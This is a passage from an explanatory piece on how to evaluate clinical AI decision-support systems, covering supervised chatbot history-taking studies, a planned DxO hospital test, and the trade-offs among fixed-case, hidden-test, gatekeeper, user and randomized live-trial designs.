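Written cases leave out most of what happens in a clinic. Patients forget things, the computer is slow, and a doctor who disagrees with the system may have no time to look into it. The Public's Radio's *in real world test an ai model did better than er doctors* covers Brodeur and colleagues' emergency experiment. In an interview for that piece, David Reich of Mount Sinai in New York said the model might be ready for use, and that the open question was how to introduce it in ways that improve care.

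Google has begun with a small study. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the safety rules they had set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. If the true rate of conversations that need stopping is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 98 is (1 − *p*)⁹⁸. This chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3%, so the result is still compatible with one conversation in 33 needing to be stopped.

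The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot took better or worse histories than a nurse would have. It does show that the conversations can take place under supervision, which researchers need to know before they start a larger trial.

Microsoft plans to test DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently, EconoTimes reports. The inputs will match only roughly, because people tell their story differently the second time. A patient who has just answered twenty questions from DxO may give the physician a clearer account, or a shorter and more irritated one. Researchers could balance this out by having DxO go first for a randomly chosen half of the patients. They could also give a second physician the transcript of DxO's conversation, which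 would add a fixed, shared input to the live test.

Only live use can show whether patients do better, but it is a poor way to find out why. If fewer patients die after a hospital installs a system, the cause could be the system's advice, extra attention from staff during the trial, or a mild winter. Randomly assigning patients or wards to the system controls for the winter but not for the extra attention. When the result is disappointing, it can be just as hard to tell whether the system gave bad advice or the doctors ignored good advice.

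### Choosing and combining designs

Fixed, shared inputs are the best choice when the claim is about judgement on given information, a trusted reference standard exists, and the evaluator needs to trace any difference to whoever made the judgement. They also let the evaluator use a paired test, because the experts and the system answer every case. The experts' answers remain valid when a new model comes out, so the evaluator only has to run the new model on the same files. When participants have to request information, a change of gatekeeper may change what they learn, so the old expert scores may no longer be a fair comparison.

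The evaluator should keep the cases hidden whenever the developers could tune the system to them or a model could have been trained on them, as is now true of almost any published case. Having a gatekeeper release information on request is worth the extra complexity if the product will decide what to ask or which tests to order. A program that reads finished X-rays makes no such choices, so a gatekeeper would only add noise to the test. Varied inputs matter most if the system will work with many scanners, writing styles or hospitals.

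With any decision-support system, a person makes the final decision, so testing the system together with its users is necessary. Live use should normally come last, since it is expensive and puts patients at risk. It can come earlier if the risk is low and written cases would miss the main difficulty, as with a program that reminds patients of appointments.

The designs work best together when they share cases. The hospital in the ultrasound example could collect the files of 300 pregnancies that the developers have never seen and give the complete files to the program and several sonographers. It could then rerun the program on altered copies of the files. Finally, it could ask a new group of sonographers to estimate the same weights, half of them with the program's advice and half without. If the program did well on the complete files but the sonographers with advice did no better than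 those without it, the hospital would know to work on how the program presents its estimates before starting a trial on the ward.

| Claim | Design | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The system judges this information at least as well as our experts | Fixed, shared files with a paired comparison | A trusted reference standard |
| Its score doesn't come from memory or from tuning to the test | The same, with a hidden test set | Cases newer than the training data, or private ones |
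| It can work up a patient from the first complaint | Information on request, then the full file for the same cases | A gatekeeper that gives everyone the same result for the same request |
| Its answers don't depend on irrelevant details | Inputs varied on purpose | A checked reference answer for every version |
| Our staff decide better with it | Staff with and without the advice, assigned at random | Enough cases in which the advice is wrong |
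| Patients are better off | Randomized trial in live use | Earlier tests that make the risk acceptable |
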